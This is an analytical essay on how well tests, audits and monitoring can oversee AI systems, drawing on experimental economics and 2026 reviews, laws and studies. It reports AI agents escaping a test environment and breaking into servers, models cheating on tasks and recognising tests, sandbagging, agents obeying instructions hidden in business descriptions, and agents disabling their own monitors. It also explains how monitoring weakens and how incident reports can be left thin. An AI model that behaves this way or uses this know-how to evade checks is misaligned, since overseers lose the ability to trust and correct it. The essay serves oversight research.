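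In November, after Anthropic had given it much wider access, METR published its own conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious concern, because a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could increase the very risk under review. But the redactions also protect a commercial lead, much as hospitals served their own patients by withholding their easiest-to-match pairs from kidney exchanges, and readers can't separate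 the two motives.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. This is a useful rule for other reviews, because readers can at least know when findings rest on evidence they can't see.

### Reviewers who need the company's consent

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that these ties would disqualify a financial auditor,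 and that METR also has too few staff for the job.

METR's willingness to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate counts somewhat against the charge that it is too close to the company. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because it can publish a criticism but can't make Anthropic delay a model or hand over a missing log.

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*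 (ABC News, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

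Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Either way, other employees may now say less to an evaluator. The researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. A company and its evaluator could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, on what staff may disclose and who decides in doubtful cases.

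### Laws that start with and without a trial

Governments have begun to turn parts of these voluntary arrangements into law. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers had therefore watched companies write frameworks for about two years, in effect an informal trial. Because the trial had no fines or compulsory reports, it could not show how companies would behave once honesty might cost them money.

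SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

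| Rule | When it starts | Trial stage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | 1 January 2027 | None |
| SB 315, Illinois | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | None, but a year to prepare for audits |
| US access to models before release | June 2026 | Voluntary, with no published results |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | Original deadline August 2026 | Supervised trials of AI systems |

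The American access scheme could have been a good pilot. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. But within weeks the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. According to Lawfare's analysis (2026), the scheme works as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme, so outsiders can't learn much from it.

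In an EU sandbox, a developer tests an AI system under a plan agreed with a national authority before putting it on the market. A developer that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the AI Act but remains liable for any damage. As adopted in 2024, the Act required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, though its timetable has been uncertain since the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. Sandboxes mainly test whether a product can meet the rules. Authorities may also learn that a rule is unworkable, but the developers most inclined to evade it probably do not volunteer.

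### What a company could leave out of a 72-hour report

A company could meet New York's deadline for incident reports and still disclose very little. Suppose one of its models breaks into someone else's server during a test. The company could first question whether the incident is critical. California's law, for instance, counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify. If the deadline runs from when the company decides that a critical incident has occurred, the company can also delay that decision. When it does report, it could truthfully write that a model "accessed an external system without authorisation during testing" and that an investigation continues. Officials would not learn which model was involved, how it got in, or whether the same fault affects other tests.

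A company that keeps few logs, or seldom searches them, will have even less to report, and even a company that does search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic disclosed these cases on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The January case came to light because Anthropic was preparing for an outside review, and a 72-hour reporting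 deadline would not have revealed it any sooner.

The fine gives companies little reason to be more open. It is at most $1 million for a first violation, which is trivial for a company worth $1.5 trillion. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost $20 million in lost business, and a concealed incident has a 10 percent chance of coming out. Concealment is then cheaper on average unless exposure would cost at least $200 million, and nearly all of that would have to come from damage to the company's reputation. But a thin report doesn't prove bad faith, because even an honest company may not know much after three days, and a confident early account could be wrong.

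A rehearsal could show how much of this matters. The organisers would invent perhaps twenty incidents, each with logs, staff messages and a few misleading clues that arrive over several simulated days. Teams playing companies would write the reports, and state officials would try to work out what had happened from those reports. Because the organisers invented the incidents, they could count how many of the important facts reached the officials.

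Some teams should earn a bonus for every fact the officials miss, as long as they obey the letter of the law. These teams would look for loopholes, which cooperative teams are less likely to do, since their mistakes would mostly reveal confusing instructions. If several teams received the same borderline case and only half reported it, the definition of a reportable incident would need work. The organisers could also repeat the exercise with a different rule, such as a deadline that runs from the first reasonable suspicion, a fixed list of questions, or a compulsory second report after 15 days. They could hide one incident in logs that no team has to search, to see whether any team finds it.

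The exercise would be less informative about motives, because a player's bonus is a poor substitute for a company's fear of lawsuits and falling share prices. Real lawyers would also have months to study the rule. Still, each session would take a day or two and wouldn't require a real accident.

### Acting before the tests are complete

The best argument for starting without full tests is that delay leaves in place the existing rules, which companies write themselves. No legislature was involved when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, and several years of tests could outlast the models they were designed for. Some evidence, such as how many serious incidents companies would report under a legal duty, is also available only once the duty takes effect.

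The main danger is that a bad rule becomes hard to remove. Medicare launched its auction over experts' objections, and years later bidders could still refuse contracts without penalty. Companies that had built their procedures around a weak reporting rule would have a reason to defend it, and the public might wrongly take a lack of reports to mean there were no incidents.

These arguments support treating rules differently. A duty to report incidents is a fairly light burden and easy to amend, and it produces information that lawmakers need for later rules, so New York has a good case for starting in January and rehearsing while the rule is in force. A rule that stops companies from training or releasing models can do more damage if it is wrong, but so can having no such rule, and a lawmaker who fears a catastrophe soon may reasonably accept a cruder one. Illinois has the easiest choice,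 because it could hold trial audits with volunteers during 2027 and correct the instructions before the first compulsory audits.

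## How far a test carries over when the participants are AI systems

The players in a trial audit would be people, as in most of the laboratory tests described so far, but the participants in debate and similar oversight methods are AI systems. An AI system can repeat a task thousands of times from the same starting point, which no human bidder can do. But it may recognise that it is being tested, its developer may replace it within months, and its copies may all make the same mistake at once.

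### What a clean record proves

Experiments with people are small because participants take time and must be paid. Kagel and Roth compared two matching algorithms in only six sessions, and their participants learned as they went, so no two markets were quite alike. An AI developer can wipe the system's memory after each trial and run the next one from the same starting point.

Suppose a company wants to know how often its AI agent ignores an instruction to stop. It runs 3,000 trials, and the agent stops every time. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher failure rate would make a clean record less likely than that. For small *p* the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

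After 3,000 clean trials, the agent could therefore still fail once in 1,000 uses, or about 1,000 times in a million. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need three million clean trials. Experiments with human participants can't approach that number. If all of the 130 or so test auctions at Caltech had tested the same rules without a failure, the bound would still have been about 2 percent.

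The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the company wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one 30 times, and the agent's behaviour depended only on the scenario, the 3,000 runs would count as only 100 independent trials. The bound would then be 3 percent.

The calculation doesn't hold if the agent can tell trials from use. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only about 300 of the 3,000 trials contain any information about its behaviour in use, and the bound rises to one in 100. If it recognises 99 in 100, about 30 trials count, and the bound rises to roughly one in ten. If it recognises every test, a clean record is compatible with any failure rate, and running more trials doesn't help. The company usually won't know which case it is in.

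### Telling a test from real use

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether somebody needed the output or was only going to score it. Given one transcript of each kind, the models ranked the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones.

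These figures show what models can do when asked, but a model working on a task may never consider the question. The scores also depend partly on which model wrote the real conversations, because every judge tended to rate Claude's as more natural than the others'.

It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which looked for signs of test awareness inside the model. In 43 percent of transcripts, the audit linked such awareness to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

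*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found little effect. In one, only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance above 1 percent. In the other, models' remarks about being tested had limited influence on their behaviour. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said that it was being tested.

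*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compares six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas people usually fear the reverse. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting its success rate in opposite directions.

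This may partly explain the mixed results. An agent may push past a warning if it believes the test measures persistence, but stop if it believes the test measures caution. Awareness of the test alone would then predict little, because its effect depends on what the agent thinks the test measures. In the experiments with OpenAI's o3 described earlier, the model's honesty similarly depended on what it believed its grader would reward.

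Economists handle a milder version of this problem by paying participants according to their choices, so a careless bid loses them money even in a laboratory. AI developers have no obvious equivalent. They can tell a model that its actions have consequences, but the model may not act as if that were true. It can also treat real use as a test, as Claude did when it broke into real systems after being told it was in a simulation.

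A system might also hide its abilities during a test. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a capable system can pretend to be a weak one but not the reverse, and ask when a company should base a system's permissions on its test results. If the more capable systems are also better aligned, testing works perfectly in their model, because the company gives more freedom to systems that show more ability and capable systems have no reason to hide it. If the more capable systems are worse aligned, the company would want to restrict them, so they would pretend to be weak. The company then does best by giving every system the same permissions, whatever the tests show.

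### The next version

Bidders in 2026 are about as clever as bidders were in 1994, so an old auction experiment can still be useful. AI models change much faster. In early November 2026 a researcher writing as peralice published evidence that models often keep cheating on a task even when it is obviously a test. Four days later, peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that this no longer held for Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment added a line to a task's instructions saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs without this line and 53 percent with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task, but anyone who had tested only Fable 5.1 would have concluded that such a line hardly matters.

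A new version of an AI system can also remove information that an oversight method depends on. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI system can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several properties that such monitoring depends on and that are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

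*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that models can solve harder problems than before without writing down any working. It says the limit used to be problems that take a strong student about six minutes, and is now problems that take about 40 minutes.

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning can also give models more control over what they write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but together they suggest that monitoring will probably get harder as models improve. A monitor that detects a system's bias by reading its reasoning, as in Bergemann and colleagues' theory, could therefore fail with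 next year's model even if it passed every test with this year's.

The argument that each change to the spectrum auction rules needed new tests applies here too, because a new model changes the participants.

### Markets with language models as traders

Researchers have begun to build testbeds that use language models instead of paid students. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats a famous double auction experiment that Vernon Smith published in 1962. In a double auction, the format of most stock exchanges, buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade happens whenever two prices meet.

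The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each trader knew only their own limit, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept, and the limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. In theory, six units should trade at about $2.00. People get close to this within a few rounds, although nobody tells them the right price. Struski and colleagues ran the market ten times with each of three models, and each run lasted five rounds. The price spread below is the typical distance of trades from $2.00, as a percentage of that price.

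| Traders | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

Only the smallest model moved steadily towards the right price, and after five rounds it was still further away than people had been after two. The models usually fell short because of haggling. Most offers improved on the last one by a single cent, and GPT-5.4's traders generally waited until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed. Each round ended after 300 turns, often before they had traded.

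Struski and colleagues leave open whether the models would eventually succeed with more turns, and the human figures come from a single session. But the double auction is about as well tested as any mechanism in economics, and its good record with people did not carry over to these models. Regulators could run into the same problem, because some researchers treat high prices and one-cent undercutting as signs that AI sellers are colluding, and these traders produced both without any evidence of collusion.

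In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market for work instead of goods. It had 25 agents, five from each of five models, and a pool of 234 tasks such as editing documents and analysing data. In each round, agents auctioned their tasks to one another. The winner was guaranteed half its bid, and the agent that posted the task decided how much of the rest to pay after seeing the work. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. They ran each experiment ten times, for 24 rounds each time.

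When agents traded with each other, the value of a completed task, minus computing costs, was 1.58 times what it was when they did all their own work. But the agents judged middling work poorly, and they underpaid for 14 percent of the work that was objectively adequate. Telling them to be honest did not consistently reduce the underpayment.

Liu and colleagues then changed one rule at a time. When agents could see which model they were dealing with, trade between different models fell sharply, and neither the quality of work nor the agents' wealth improved. A designer might have expected this openness to help. The FCC was similarly surprised when publishing bidders' names helped them retaliate against each other.

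Even in these tests, one task could take 15 minutes, so hundreds of rounds would have taken weeks. To save time, Liu and colleagues stored finished work and reused it when the same combination of task, model and skill came up again, but the agents still made every bid and payment decision anew. The researchers see testing with real platforms and users as the next step.

### Copies that make the same mistake

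Bidders in a human market rarely all make the same mistake, but a hundred copies of one model may share a blind spot. Suppose nine judges are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they are copies that always err on the same cases, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as a single judge. Real copies fall in between, since models choose their words partly at random.

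In Struski and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4's traders came close to the bad extreme in one respect. In all but one case, the first trader to reply to the other side's opening offer started at its own limit, offering to give up its entire profit.

Different models can share a fault too. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with live music, and the customer's agent had to find the cheapest restaurant that offered both.

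Given a short list of the best matches, the better models came close to the best possible result. But they all tended to accept the first offer to arrive, taking it 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never. This usually gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In a real market, businesses would then compete on speed more than on price or quality. Customers' gains also fell when the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

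A change to the market's rules might fix the preference for first offers. The market could collect offers until a deadline and show them to the agent together. The stronger models picked almost evenly among identical businesses in a list of search results, so order may have little effect on their choices when all the offers arrive at once. Using several different models would not have fixed the preference, because every model had it.

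Shared faults are especially dangerous when somebody exploits them, because a text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool most of the others, whereas a con artist has to persuade human customers one at a time. Some businesses in the simulation hid false instructions in their descriptions, such as an emergency notice ordering agents to avoid their competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to the dishonest business.

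Bansal and colleagues warn that some problems are "apparent only at scale", even when each part works well in isolation. Their agents did not learn from one day to the next, so the simulation could not show how such a market would develop. The models they tested are also at least a year old.

### An economic test before launch

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose a standard test for AI systems that will act in markets and organisations. They point to the 2010 stock market flash crash, which arose from automated systems interacting at high speed, although no single trading program was designed to cause it. Testing one model with one user at a time would not reveal such a danger.

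In this scheme, an evaluator first has the model play games that economists have used for decades to study people. In a trust game, for instance, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. The evaluator varies the stakes, roles and wording, then estimates which preferences would best explain the model's choices.

GPT-4o played 18 such scenarios in each of 50 sessions. Its estimated dislike of being better off than the other player was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. In a simplified version of the formula, that fraction of a player's lead is subtracted from the value of their payoff. Suppose a player can either keep $10 and leave the other with nothing, or split the money equally. Keeping it all is worth $3.30 to GPT-4o ($10 − $6.70) and $7.60 to the average person, so GPT-4o prefers the $5 from an even split. GPT-4o's choices also changed very little when the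 payoffs did, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "nice but naïve".

The estimates can then guide training. A few hundred examples taught one copy of GPT-4o to pursue its own gain, and another to give weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. When pairs of copies set prices against each other, the original model's prices rose to the monopoly level or beyond, and the selfish version's settled at that level. The other trained version resisted stable collusion. It also became much better at refusing disguised harmful requests, but it stated falsehoods as often as before.

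Finally, the evaluator tests the model in situations it has not seen and certifies it for a "deployment envelope", which specifies the model's version, instructions and tools, the field it works in and the decisions it may take. If any of these changes, the certificate may lapse until the evaluator tests the model again. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because it stops a company from relying on old results for a new model. Retesting would be expensive for companies that update their models every few weeks.

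Chen and colleagues want the law to treat test detection like a defeat device, the software some carmakers used to cut exhaust emissions only during tests. Evaluators would draw each test from a huge number of variations and be suspicious of a model that behaves fairly regardless of the stakes. But a model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, whereas an engineer has to write a defeat device. A capable model could also respond sensibly to the stakes in every test and still behave differently in use.

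### Realistic tests and monitoring after launch

Testing is still useful despite these problems, because developers can make tests harder to recognise. If a more realistic design cut the share of tests the agent recognised from 99 to 50 percent, about 1,500 of the 3,000 trials would be useful instead of 30. The bound would then fall from about one in ten to one in 500.

One testing method has the new model write the last reply in real conversations. Li and colleagues found that these transcripts still carried traces of the model that had written the earlier replies, even after they replaced the last nine messages. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to weaken its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment in which this brought the model's behaviour closer to its behaviour in use. OpenAI now directly tracks the gap between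 how models behave in tests and in use, which at least shows how far to trust each test.

Monitoring after launch observes real use, so its results don't have to carry over from a test. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitors can detect mistakes or unauthorised actions and trigger automatic safeguards or a human review. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of an agent's failures and finds none in 30,000 real uses. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/(0.8 × 30,000), or one in 8,000. That allows up to 125 failures in a million uses, compared with 1,000 after the laboratory trials alone.

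The 80 percent catch rate is the weak point. Developers usually estimate it with another test, in which they plant failures and count how many the monitor finds. If the monitor catches only 20 percent, the bound is one in 2,000. The catch rate may also fall with each new model if systems do more of their reasoning where the monitor can't see it. The institute says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

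Releasing a system to a few users first also limits the damage if all its copies share a fault, as long as the fault appears during that stage. Combining staged release with monitoring can work well for an agent that books travel, since a wrong booking is cheap to refund and each mistake the monitor catches helps developers improve the next version. It offers much less protection against an agent that could disable its own monitor, because people might not observe any failures after the first.
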